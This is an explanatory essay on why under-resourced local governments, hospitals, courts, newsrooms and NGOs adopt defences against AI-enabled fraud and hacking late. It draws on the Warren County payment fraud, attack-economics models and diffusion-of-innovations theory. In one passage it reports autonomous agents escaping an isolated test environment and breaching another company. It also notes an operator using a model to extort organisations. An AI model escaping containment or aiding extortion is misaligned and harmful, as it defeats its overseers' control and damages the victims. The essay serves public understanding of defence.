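# How awareness of AI-enabled threats spreads unevenly among under-resourced institutions

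## The institutions, the threats and the steps from warning to defence

Local governments, hospitals, courts, small newsrooms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) hold money and records that criminals want, and the smaller ones have few people whose job is to protect either. Artificial intelligence has made many attacks on them cheaper to mount and harder to recognise. Warnings about these attacks circulate widely, yet some institutions act on them long after others, and some never do. Warren County, in upstate New York, received a warning about one kind of fraud five months before losing $3.3 million to it.

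### A warning in Warren County

In July 2025 Peckham Industries, which sells road materials to the county, warned its customers by post and email about a risk of fraud. According to DeDe's article in the local *Chronicle*, *Warren County's misspent millions*, the company asked them to verify any request to change its banking details, review their own procedures, watch for anomalies in messages under its name and educate their staff. An engineer in the county's public works department received the letter, as did two towns whose supervisors sit on the county board. The board's chair, Kevin Geraghty, says in WAMC's *Warren County leaders pointing fingers after $3 million fraud scam* (2026) that his secretary also received something from Peckham and did not share it with him. The county treasurer, Christine Norton, whose office pays the bills, says that nobody passed the alert to her staff.

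On 12 November a man rang the treasurer's office, and an employee let slip some information about Peckham. He rang back the next day, used that information to pass as a Peckham representative, and asked to set up electronic payments. Staff sent him to a form on the county's website. *Sheriff: Details on the fraud* (DeDe, 2026) reports the county sheriff, Jim LaFarr, as saying that nobody checked the caller or the form. The office paid $2.1 million into the new account on 12 December and $1.2 million on 23 December. The county learned of the fraud that same day, when Peckham asked why it had not been paid. The bank returned the second payment. By April 2026 investigators had traced most of the first, which does not mean the county had recovered it, and the county's insurance covered only $250,000 of such a loss.

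Neither the sheriff nor the treasurer has suggested that the caller used AI. Staff told investigators that he had a thick accent and was very hard to understand. Synthetic speech can remove such clues, though they did not help here. AI lets more criminals try the same approach and sound better when they do.

The two officials disagree about whether the warning mattered. LaFarr calls it "white noise", because the county's bank phoned to say that the first payment looked fraudulent and the treasurer's office approved it anyway. Norton (2026) disputes this in *2025 Fiscal Year in Review*, saying that the bank reconfirmed the amount and the authorisation but did not mention fraud. She maintains that the loss would never have happened if everyone in the payment chain had seen Peckham's letter. LaFarr's remedy, reported in DeDe's *Sheriff vs. Treasurer in Warren County’s case of mis-paid millions*,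 is a single call to Peckham on a trusted number. Peckham had asked its customers to do much the same in July, so the officials partly agree, but they differ over whether a letter would have been enough to prompt a call.

### What the institutions share and where they differ

An under-resourced institution is an organisation that provides a public service but has few or no security staff and little money for security. The definition includes a rural clinic but not a large teaching hospital with its own security team. An AI-enabled threat is an attack or fraud that AI makes cheaper, faster, larger in scale or more convincing. Most of these threats are old crimes, often involving the same demands for money or passwords that institutions faced ten years ago.

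All five kinds of institution have public duties they cannot easily suspend and hold sensitive data such as patient files, sealed court records and the names of reporters' sources. In *Target-rich, cyber-poor*, a World Economic Forum article, Ruger and Barbeschi argue that attackers exploit the urgency of work at hospitals and NGOs, which cannot tolerate downtime. When attacks struck two hospitals in north Delhi in June 2025, staff lost access to digital records and switched to manual systems.

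Skilled staff are also scarce. CyberScoop's *Cyber experts call for supercharging volunteer network to protect community organizations* notes that larger companies and governments offer security specialists higher salaries than a rural hospital or a small municipality can. Equipment and paperwork also go out of date. Warren County's written procedures for electronic payments date from 2017 and its banking agreements from 1998, according to Norton's review of the county's finances.

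The differences matter as much to anyone who wants to change what these institutions do. Details vary by country, but the broad pattern is as follows.

| Institution | Who pays | Who can order it to act | What an outage costs the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | Local taxpayers, with grants from higher levels of government | Its elected board; state or national lawmakers | Late payments, closed counters, slower emergency dispatch |
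| Hospital | Insurers, patients, public health budgets | Health regulators and public payers | Delayed or diverted treatment |
| Court | State, county or national budgets | Higher courts and court administrators | Postponed hearings, longer waits in custody |
| Small newsroom | Readers, advertisers, donors | Its owner; a government has little say over a free press | Less local news |
| NGO | Donors and grant-makers | Its own board; funders, through grant conditions | Interrupted aid |

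Authority can be split even inside one institution. Warren County's treasurer is elected, so the board that sets policy did not appoint the person who carries it out. Warren County (2026) announced that the board voted in August 2026 to introduce a local law that would create a finance department under a commissioner the board chooses. A four-person newsroom doesn't have this split, but nobody outside it can require it to take security measures.

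### The security poverty line

The security analyst Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for organisations that cannot afford an effective level of security, usually because they lack money for IT. *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (Nather, 2011) describes how this lack of money leads to further problems. An organisation with one IT employee, or none, depends on outside suppliers, so it loses control over its own systems and leaves decisions about risk to others. It runs everything on old hardware until the hardware breaks. It also cannot divide duties among different people, a safeguard that better-funded organisations use to prevent one person's mistake from resulting in a payment.

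Nather also roughly surveyed what $2,000 would buy. The affordable products were mostly the oldest and least effective: firewalls, antivirus software, and a scanner that lists faults the organisation cannot afford to fix. Free software doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to know how to install and maintain it. Organisations in this position patch what they have and concentrate on satisfying their auditors, and she argues that many remain stuck in it.

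There is no agreement on where the line falls. Nather challenged other security professionals to say what a company of 50 people needs to buy, even with unlimited funds. When somebody later asked security experts for a minimum set of tools, their lists ran from four items to thirty-one, according to a summary of one of her talks by Jisc, the British body that provides digital services to universities. The phrase is therefore a good description of a condition but a poor way to measure it. Surveys in which organisations rate their own resilience come closer to measuring it, and in these, NGOs and public bodies report weakness more often than companies do.

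The phrase "target rich, resource poor" also describes how institutions look to an attacker. Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used it at a conference in October 2022 to explain why the agency would concentrate on water utilities, hospitals and schools. Nextgov's *CISA to Focus on Water, Education and Health Sectors* (2022) quotes her introducing it with "what we call", so the agency had probably been using it already. MeriTalk reported that her examples were nonprofit hospitals, small water facilities and school districts, none of which has a large security team. CISA later changed the phrase to "target-rich, cyber-poor", and other writers have extended it to municipal governments and NGOs. Courts and newsrooms rarely appear on these lists, although *Closing the cyber equity gap*, by Bosco, Daniel and Reitinger, places journalists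 below the security poverty line, alongside schools, medical practices and civil society groups.

### The threats

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data, often after stealing it, so that criminals can demand payment. Even if the victim restores its files, the criminals may still have copies. The Center for Internet Security, in *K-12 Orgs Concerned about Security Budget, Threats*, warns that a US school district may spend months and more than $1 million on recovery. AI speeds up criminals' preparation, from finding a weak system to picking out the most damaging files.

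Phishing uses deceptive messages to make people reveal passwords, open harmful files or send money. Larger attacks often begin this way, because an attacker with a working password doesn't need to break in. AI writes fluent messages tailored to each recipient at almost no cost, without the spelling mistakes that staff once learned to look for.

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. Despite its name, the fraud does not need email, and Warren County's caller used a telephone and a web form. The victim usually owes the money and expects to pay it, and only the account number is wrong. AI helps the criminal copy a supplier's writing style and keep up a plausible correspondence with several victims at once.

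A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. A criminal can use one to phone a finance clerk while posing as the clerk's manager. AI can make a clone from a short recording, and public bodies publish many recordings. Warren County, for example, posts its board meetings on YouTube, according to the minutes of the Warren County Board of Supervisors' *Organization Meeting* (2026).

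Fabricated recordings are audio, images or video of events that never happened. AI lets people with no studio and little skill produce them. They particularly threaten courts and newsrooms, which must decide whether material from outsiders is genuine. A wrong decision damages the institution's main work, even if nobody has broken into its computers.

### The basic defences

A patch is a software update that closes a known security flaw. Installing one can break an old program that a hospital or a court still relies on, so somebody has to test it first and choose a time for the restart. AI shortens the time attackers need to turn a published flaw into an attack, so patching late is more dangerous than it used to be.

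Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a small physical key. CISA explains in its advice to schools that a criminal who steals the password generally still can't get into the account. This protection matters more as AI makes passwords easier to steal. Some phishing attacks capture the second proof too, so CISA recommends that schools use forms of multi-factor authentication that resist phishing.

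Backups, or spare copies of data, let a ransomware victim rebuild its systems without paying the ransom, provided that the intruder could not reach the copies and somebody has practised restoring them. Backups cannot undo the theft of data, so they offer less protection on their own when AI makes theft faster.

In a call-back check, an employee confirms a request by calling the supposed sender on a number already on file. The employee doesn't have to detect a cloned voice, because they hang up and call the real person. Using the number on file matters because a fraudulent request can supply its own. The form sent to Warren County included a telephone number, and a call to it would presumably have reached the fraudster or an accomplice. The bank's calls were no substitute, if Norton describes them correctly, because they established only that the county wanted to pay.

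The check costs almost nothing, but it has to be made by someone who knows the vendor. Norton told WAMC that public works dealt with the vendors, and that a vendor would not have known her staff if they had called.

### Five steps from warning to defence

Between a warning and a working defence an institution has to pass through five steps:

1. It hears of the threat.
2. It believes that the threat applies to it.
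3. It is able to respond, with the money, skill and authority that a response takes.
4. It acts, by putting a protective measure into use.
5. It keeps the measure going.

Awareness means having heard of a threat and believing that it exists and could affect one's own organisation. Adoption means putting a protective measure into use and keeping it in use. A late adopter is an organisation that adopts a measure much later than most comparable organisations, though it may have been aware of the threat all along.

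Warren County had trouble at every step. Several people there opened a letter about the threat, but the office that made payments says it never saw one. Geraghty said the alert did not reach him because he does not write the bills, so the warning looked like somebody else's business. A whole institution can also decide that a warning does not concern it. Many small organisations think they are too small to interest criminals, according to CISA's *Target Rich, Cyber Poor*.

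The office's ability to act on a warning was also doubtful. The deputy treasurer who made the payments had been in the post for four months. LaFarr says the office had no procedures for such transfers, while Norton says it had informal but documented ones.

On 19 December the board adopted a policy on electronic payments, but nobody had yet applied it to the fraudulent account when the second payment went there four days later.

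Keeping a measure going is the hardest step to observe, because a lapse cannot be seen until something goes wrong. At the January 2026 meeting of the Warren County Board of Supervisors, a resident asked whether the county still had a policy of training employees to verify changed banking details by telephone. The minutes record no answer. The board's *Resolution No. 273 of 2026* (2026) later set up a working group to carry out the investigators' recommendations. The group will dissolve once the board has approved that work, and a standing committee will take over.

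Easterly took an optimistic view of warnings in a speech described in Matishak's *CISA to focus on hospital, school, and water cybersecurity*, saying, "When you understand what the threat is you can prepare yourself." She compared this to learning that a burglar had robbed the house next door. By contrast, Nather, in a talk summarised by Jisc, urges the profession to move from awareness to capability, which includes having enough influence to get past whoever is blocking a change. Warren County's experience fits Nather's view better, but one county's case is not enough to tell how often each step fails elsewhere.

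The steps also do not have to happen in order. If an email provider switches on multi-factor authentication for every customer, a clinic can have the protection before anyone there has heard of the threat.

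## How AI makes small institutions worth attacking

Until recently, most organisations that thought they were too small to interest criminals may have been right. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that AI is making this belief false. They write about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. Most of their examples are companies, some of them large, but they also mention small organisations in health and education. The description fits a county government or a rural hospital at least as well as a business.

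### Why weak targets used to escape

Before AI, nearly every stage of an attack, from choosing the victim to finding the files worth stealing, needed a skilled person. Such people were scarce, partly because the software industry pays well for the same skills. Skilled criminals had more weak targets than they had time to attack. Police and prosecutors pursued the people behind the most damaging attacks, and governments, including those of Russia and China, often pressed domestic hackers not to cause trouble abroad.

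An organisation that spent little on security therefore usually got through the year unharmed, which seemed to justify spending little the next year. Murphy and Stone call this "security by obscurity". Their evidence is indirect. Companies tend to raise their security budgets sharply only after an attack, as if their leaders had expected to be left alone.

That explanation is plausible for a company with money to spare, but less convincing for an organisation below Nather's security poverty line, which would spend little whatever it thought of the risk. When attacks become more common, leaders who were relying on obscurity for protection may decide to spend more on security, but those without money can't.

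### When an attack pays

An attack pays when p × V > c, where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is what the criminal expects to take if it does, and c is what it costs. Murphy and Stone likewise write that criminals do not launch an attack that returns less than a dollar for each dollar spent. Dividing by p gives the smallest target worth attacking, V = c ÷ p.

Suppose, using purely illustrative figures, that each attack costs $2,000 and 2% of attacks succeed. To break even, an attacker needs each successful attack to yield $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $200 and nothing else changes, that threshold drops to $10,000, so institutions that would yield between $10,000 and $100,000 become worth attacking. If weak defences also double the chance of success to 4%, the threshold falls to $5,000.

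V is the amount the criminal can expect to collect, not the victim's loss, so it includes the chance that the victim refuses to pay. A clinic with a one-in-four chance of paying $40,000 has a V of $10,000. An institution with a small security budget can still have a large V. The fraudster who targeted Warren County could aim for millions because the county pays large bills to its suppliers.

The rule leaves out the scarcity of attackers. A criminal with time for only ten attacks a year will choose the ten most profitable, so a small town may be left alone even if attacking it would be profitable. AI could also weaken this protection by letting the same criminal attempt a thousand attacks a year.

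### Three ways AI lowers the cost

Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce the human labour each attack requires. An AI system can do much of the work without supervision. This matters most when many targets become available at once, such as after someone publishes a large batch of stolen passwords.

AI also lets more people carry out attacks. Someone with no background in computing once had to study for a long time before attempting anything serious, which was rarely worth the effort. An AI system can now coach them through it.

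The remaining effect is on the risk of punishment, which a sensible criminal counts as part of c. Investigators often recognise attackers by their habits, such as the code they reuse, the hours they work and the way they name files. An attack that AI writes and runs has fewer of these traces. Murphy and Stone expect attackers to gain mainly in the short term, because investigators will find new methods. This effect probably matters least for small institutions, because if the police concentrate on the most damaging attacks, someone who robs a small town was already less likely to be punished.

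When the paper appeared in August 2025, its evidence that AI could do this work came largely from benchmarks and a security company's demonstration. That same month, Anthropic described a real case in which one operator had used its Claude model to extort many organisations, including health and government bodies. Self-spreading malicious programs have attacked many victims automatically for decades, but they treat all victims alike, whereas extortion usually requires somebody to work out what each victim has to lose. One operator doing that to many organisations is what we would expect from Murphy and Stone's argument about labour, although a single case cannot show how common it is.

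There is also evidence that AI can speed up attacks. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its autonomous agents had escaped an isolated test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. According to Carrier Management (2026), the breach took hours, while a human would probably have needed weeks. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards for the test, so a criminal using a public product would not necessarily do as well.

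### Less time to install a patch

Murphy and Stone also argue that organisations used to have some time to install a patch before criminals exploited the flaw it fixed. Publishing a patch reveals that the flaw exists, but turning that knowledge into a working attack took skill, and many criminals waited for a researcher to publish a demonstration. WannaCry, the ransomware that hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, began to spread about two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, so anyone who installed the patch within six weeks was safe from that flaw.

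The authors expect AI to shorten this period sharply. While helping to build a test of AI hacking ability, one of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious published flaws within hours.

Equifax, an American credit-reporting agency, shows why having less time to patch is dangerous even for an organisation that heeds warnings. In March 2017 the Department of Homeland Security alerted the company to a serious flaw. Equifax circulated the notice widely, and its staff believed they had finished patching within days, but they had missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it two months later, and the company took another 76 days to notice them, by which time they had stolen records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had not completed an accurate inventory of its systems, which an audit had recommended years earlier. An organisation in the same position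 today might have days, rather than two months, to find the forgotten application.

Small institutions face a further delay because they rely on suppliers. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software built into many other products. The fix was simple, but customers had to wait for each product's maker to add it, test it and send out an update. This took weeks, and the update never came if the maker had gone out of business, so even a hospital that installed updates promptly could remain exposed.

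Most organisations are far from able to fix security flaws as fast as experts now recommend. A June 2026 CISA directive requires US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The directive does not bind local governments or hospitals. By comparison, a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cited found that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

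Whether attackers have become faster depends on the measure. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses records from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit. The median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, and the share they exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future gives a much shorter average time, which dropped from 72 hours to 24, but he must be measuring something narrower.

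Google's researchers come closest to testing Murphy and Stone's mechanism. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the rise to attackers exploiting high-risk flaws quickly, not to a large increase in attacks on flaws still unknown to software makers. One of the researchers suggests that criminals may find it easier to have AI analyse published patches than to look for new flaws. If so, the institutions that patch late will suffer most of the harm.

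### When both sides invest more

AI helps defenders to find flaws too, so it is natural to ask which side gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the answer can depend on how much both sides are already investing. They consider a system with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker's effort, A, is the number of flaws the attacker expects to find, and the defender's effort, D, is the number the defender expects to find and fix. If each side searches at random, the defender misses a fraction (N − D) ÷ N of the flaws. The attacker can therefore expect to hold this many usable ones, for efforts no larger than N:

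A × (N − D) ÷ N

Two cases for a system with ten flaws, worked out from this formula, show what follows.

| Attacker's effort | Usable flaws if the defender matches it | Usable flaws if the defender stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.0 |

When the attacker and defender both do little searching, they seldom find the same flaws, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. As both search more, the defender has fewer flaws left to find. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching by both leaves the attacker fewer to exploit, and none if the defender finds them all.

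The right-hand column is bad news for institutions that invest little, because the result favours defenders only if they keep up with attackers. If the attacker's effort grows and the defender's does not, the attacker's position keeps improving. Murphy and Stone's main objection to debates about whether AI favours attack or defence is that the debates assume defenders will respond, when many organisations don't.

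Garfinkel and Dafoe use "defender" to mean everyone with an interest in fixing the software, including its maker, and they count only flaws that this whole group has failed to find. The model therefore needs some care when applied to a single clinic. Microsoft and its customers together might well reach the favourable half while the clinic remains near the top of the table, because a flaw that Microsoft has fixed stays open on the clinic's computers until somebody installs the update.

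The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would help the defender, so Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They leave phishing and other deception for later work. Their result does not directly apply to a fraud like Warren County's, where the only thing to exploit was a payment procedure.

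Some researchers doubt that an overall verdict on whether AI favours attackers or defenders would be very useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that "offense-defense balance" can refer to spending, damage, difficulty or the incentive to attack, and that the aim in every case is to shift the balance towards defence. It would be more useful for a county treasurer to know whether attacks on offices like hers are getting cheaper faster than she can strengthen her defences.

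### The surge in recorded flaws

People found security flaws much faster in 2026 than in 2025. The public catalogue of known flaws gained 4,275 entries in January and 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). It gained about 106,000 in the first eleven months, compared with about 47,800 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 on 13 November. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes searches using AI account for most of the increase. The number of patches has also grown. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October.

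The CVE totals exaggerate the change. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that some bodies have been adding old records to the catalogue, and more organisations can now file entries. A newly recorded flaw was also already in the software, and somebody has often fixed it by the time it is recorded.

Not every software fix creates separate work. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, mentions single updates with as many as 1,000 fixes and calls the number a misleading guide to risk. A small office whose computers update themselves may need only one restart to install a thousand fixes. Updating is much harder for a hospital that runs dozens of specialised products, some too old to update safely.

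Attackers use very few of these flaws, which is the main reason to doubt that the surge has made anyone less safe. By Garrity's count, the share with evidence of exploitation fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and it was still about 1.4% in mid-November. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3%, which is no higher than the rate for the rest. He concludes that AI's effect has been "real but modest" and that the industry has overstated it.

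However, the number of exploited flaws still grows when they remain a steady share of a fast-growing total. VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November, compared with 884 added in all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). Garrity's analysis also stops at the end of June, before about two thirds of the flaws recorded between January and November appeared.

The share is an even poorer guide to who gets attacked, because criminals can use one flaw against thousands of organisations. An estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, a medical-records program that is free and so likely to appeal to clinics with little money. In November 2026 the catalogue gained more than 100 entries for flaws in OpenEMR. VulnCheck, which had published many of them, set up decoy copies of the program in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under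 Siege* that attacks on five of the flaws began within 24 hours of their entry in the catalogue. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, which came from twelve internet addresses and used eight flaws. None of the eight appeared on CISA's list of exploited flaws, so a clinic that relied on the list to decide what to patch would have seen no reason to patch them quickly.

The decoys show attempts, not successful attacks on real clinics, and Baines does not say whether the attackers used AI. Still, the case fits the argument, because a handful of attackers repeatedly targeted a product for small institutions at what must have been very low cost per attempt.

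### Can small victims pay enough?

The most serious limit on this argument is that poor institutions have little money to take. However cheap an attack becomes, it is unprofitable if the victim pays nothing. Some criminals will presumably attack a small charity, discover that it has no money and look elsewhere, although they may damage its systems first.

An attack that earns little can still do a lot of harm. WannaCry's victims sent its operators only about $250,000, yet Murphy and Stone put the worldwide economic losses at more than $4 billion. WannaCry is an imperfect example because it is unclear whether its makers mainly wanted money. But if c, the cost of an attack, is low enough, an attack that brings in a few thousand dollars can be worth making even when it closes a clinic for a week.

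### Will criminals hold back?

Perhaps criminals left weak targets alone to avoid provoking governments, rather than because attacks cost too much. Shutting down a hospital attracts far more police attention than robbing a shop. If that is why they held back, cheap AI would change little.

Murphy and Stone reply that restraint works only if nearly everyone practises it, and that coordination becomes harder as AI brings in more attackers. They add that criminals are poor at predicting how much damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, said it had not meant to cause the fuel shortages that followed. The second reply is stronger because it applies even to attackers who want to be careful, but neither is evidence of how much restraint there was to begin with.

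### Do defenders gain as much?

Murphy and Stone accept that AI will help defenders considerably. Software makers can use it to write fixes and check new code before release, and organisations can use it to list their equipment and notice intruders. They expect defenders to win decisively at noticing intruders in the end.

They doubt that much of this will reach trailing-edge organisations. Writing fixes faster has limited benefit, because that step seldom causes the delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, reports that software makers fixed 96.9% of the flaws it found before its deadline for publishing them. The long delays come afterwards, when customers have to install the fixes. Tools that list equipment or monitor networks also have to be adapted to each organisation's mix of systems, which costs money and takes staff.

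Garrity is more hopeful. He thinks that, for now, giving defenders advanced models is more likely to strengthen software than to let attackers find flaws before its makers do. This is compatible with Murphy and Stone's position, because he is writing about the makers of software and they are writing about its slowest users. Those users benefit indirectly when better software reaches them, but an institution still needs somebody to act on what an AI tool finds. A specialist at the Center for Internet Security told Axios, for *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level*, that in some places the head of IT is also the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson.

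Defenders can slow attacks down, an advantage that requires no AI. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the examples of requiring a person's approval before a risky action and limiting the rate of transfers. In its mathematical model, a small improvement in the defenders' speed relative to the attackers' can offset a very large increase in the number of attacks. A call-back check is a delay of this kind, because a clerk must make a telephone call before any money moves, however quickly AI produced the false invoice.

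### Why not wait?

An organisation might accept this and still decide to spend nothing on prevention until criminals have clearly noticed it. Waiting looks rational if a breach would cost less than preventing one.

Murphy and Stone give three reasons against it. First, if attacks rise across the economy, many victims will try to hire security staff at once, and there are already too few. Second, repairs are slow even with staff and money. Equifax had spent two years on a modernisation plan and still missed several of its main goals when it was attacked. Third, much of the harm falls on other people. A company can leave that harm out of its accounts, but hospitals and counties exist to serve the patients and residents who would be harmed, so for public institutions this third reason is the most persuasive.

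All three reasons are meant to persuade an organisation that could spend more but has chosen not to. A county with one IT employee may agree with all of them and still have nobody free to install the patches.

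## Why protective measures spread slowly and unevenly

Staff shortages can explain why a county adopts a protective measure late, but not why some understaffed counties adopt it years before others. Researchers have studied such differences since the 1940s, at first mainly among farmers and doctors. They use the term "diffusion" for the spread of an idea or practice through a population over time.

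The best-known account of the subject is Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003). One of its examples is the use of citrus fruit to prevent scurvy. In 1601 a sea captain, James Lancaster, gave the sailors on one of his four ships lemon juice every day, and they stayed healthy. On the other three ships, 110 of 278 sailors had died of scurvy by the middle of the voyage. A naval doctor confirmed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured the disease. The British Navy readily accepted new ships and guns, but it did not adopt citrus fruit until 1795.

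### Who adopts first

Much of the theory goes back to a 1943 study in which Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross asked 259 Iowa farmers about adopting hybrid seed corn. The new seed was much better than the old, but farmers took about nine years on average to adopt it after first hearing of it. By 1933, after five years, 10% had adopted it. By 1936, 40% had, and by 1941 only two farmers had not adopted it. The total number of adopters over time forms an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt.

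Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but they most often said neighbours had persuaded them to use it. Rogers concludes that mass media are good at making an innovation known, while peers are better at getting people to adopt it. By this reasoning, a town clerk can learn about payment fraud from a federal alert, but the clerk of the next town is more likely to get her to change how she pays invoices.

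Rogers sorts adopters into five groups by how early they take up a new idea: innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. Innovators have contacts well beyond their own community and can tolerate uncertainty. Members of the late majority tend to be poorer, follow the mass media less and learn about new ideas from their peers.

Organisations show a similar pattern. In an earlier edition of the book, Rogers (1983) cites Mohr's study of how readily county health departments took up new public-health ideas. Resources, the director's attitudes and features of the organisation together accounted for about 63% of the variation. Rotter and Bailkoski (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *AI Adoption in NGOs* and found that larger NGOs were ahead in using AI. Neither study is about security. Few researchers seem to have tracked a security measure from one small institution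 to the next as Ryan and Gross tracked seed corn, so applying the theory to security relies heavily on analogy.

People with more resources don't always adopt first, either. Frank Cancian reanalysed 49 data sets on farmers. In 23 of them, farmers slightly below the middle in status were ahead of those slightly above it early in an innovation's spread, perhaps because the lower-status farmers had less to lose.

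Rogers finds that the people who most need an innovation are generally the last to adopt it. One cause is that advisers concentrate on those who welcome them. A security agency that offers workshops to whoever signs up could easily fill them with counties that already have a security officer.

### Five attributes that speed adoption

Rogers identifies five attributes that explain much of the difference in how fast innovations spread: relative advantage, compatibility, complexity, trialability and observability. Complexity slows adoption, and the other four speed it up. Adoption depends on how potential adopters perceive these attributes, which may differ from what an expert would measure.

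| Attribute | Multi-factor authentication | Call-back check |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage: it seems better than current practice | Stops most intruders who have only a password, but staff mainly notice an extra step | Can stop a large theft, but nearly every call confirms an honest request |
| Compatibility: it fits existing values, experience and needs | Awkward where staff share computers or have no work phone | Can feel like distrust of a manager or a familiar supplier |
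| Complexity: it is hard to understand or use | Someone has to enrol staff, replace lost devices and deal with old software | Easy to explain, but someone has to keep the list of numbers correct |
| Trialability: people can try it on a small scale | One department can go first | The office can start with changes to bank details |
| Observability: others can see the results | Other institutions rarely see it or the break-ins it prevents | Leaves little to see unless a call exposes a fraud |

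According to Rogers, relative advantage and compatibility matter most to how quickly an innovation spreads. Both measures are weak on these. The call-back check is simple, which should help it spread, but Rogers also finds that innovations consisting only of an idea, with no equipment, tend to spread slowly because they are hard to observe. The check also has no salespeople, because there is little money to be made from persuading treasurers to phone suppliers, whereas companies sell login products to hospitals.

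Adopters also change what they adopt, which Rogers calls re-invention. He considers this mostly healthy, since people keep using something they have fitted to their own needs. In one study he describes, about half of 53 local government agencies altered a computer planning tool that a federal agency had promoted. Agencies altered it more often when the promoters had only made them aware of it than when the promoters had advised them during its introduction. With a security measure, a small change can remove the protection. For example, an office may believe it has adopted the call-back check even though it calls the number on the request form instead of the one on file.

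### A benefit that nobody sees

A preventive innovation is something people adopt now to avoid an unwanted event that might happen later. Rogers observes that the motivation to adopt is weak because the event may never happen even to those who do nothing. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) adds that the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) lists burglar alarms and flood insurance among the preventive measures that are particularly hard to get people to adopt.

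A hospital that turns on multi-factor authentication and goes a year without a breach cannot tell whether the measure worked or nobody attacked. A neighbouring hospital that did nothing may also have avoided a breach, and saved the money. A farmer who planted hybrid corn, by contrast, could see whether it worked by comparing two fields at harvest.

Awareness can be far more common than adoption. In surveys in countries such as India and Pakistan, at least 80% of parents of child-bearing age said that they knew about family planning and favoured it, but only 15% to 20% had adopted a method. Rogers suggests that the methods were hard to get or had unwelcome side effects.

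An event that turns a favourable attitude into action can close this gap. Rogers calls such an event a cue-to-action and gives the example of a pregnancy scare. For a county, the cue might be a fraud at the county next door. Such cues would help explain why, as Murphy and Stone observed, companies tend to raise their security budgets sharply only after an attack.

### The arithmetic of imitation

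The marketing scholar Frank Bass turned the S-shaped curve into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), and it gave good predictions of when sales of eleven household products had peaked. If F is the share of a population that has adopted by time t, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last factor, 1 − F, is the share that has not yet adopted. Each remaining member adopts at a rate of p + qF. The constant p stands for outside influence, such as advertising or official advice, which works even if nobody else has adopted. The constant q stands for imitation, which has a stronger effect as F rises.

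Consider two groups of institutions, with invented values. In the well-connected group, p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 per year. Members adopt at a rate of 3% a year at the start, and once half have adopted, the rest do so at 23% a year. In the poorly connected group, p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, so the corresponding rates are 1% and 11%. Solving the equation gives the time to half adoption:

t = ln(2 + q/p) ÷ (p + q)

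This is about 6.3 years for the well-connected group and 14.7 for the other. When the first group reaches half, the second is at about 12%.

| Years since the measure appeared | Well-connected group | Poorly connected group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 8% |
| 10 | 84% | 25% |
| 15 | 98% | 52% |
| 20 | over 99% | 76% |

The gap between the groups peaks at nearly 60 percentage points after about 11 years, then shrinks. A survey can therefore show a growing or shrinking gap depending on its timing, even if nothing about the institutions has changed.

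Either kind of influence can help the slower group. Tripling p to 0.03 brings its halfway point forward to 9.4 years, and doubling q to 0.4 brings it forward to 9.1. MS-ISAC provides threat warnings and security services to US state and local governments, but membership is no longer free. An institution that leaves for that reason may lose some of both kinds of influence.

These values are only illustrative. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, gives typical averages of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q, so the slower group imitates about half as strongly as buyers of ordinary products. The model also has limits, several of which Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) describe in *The Bass Model*. It assumes that everyone in the group can meet everyone else and that all eventually adopt. Forecasts are also too optimistic because most data on past innovations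 come from successful products. For small institutions, the assumption of eventual adoption is the most doubtful, since some never adopt and others adopt and then stop.

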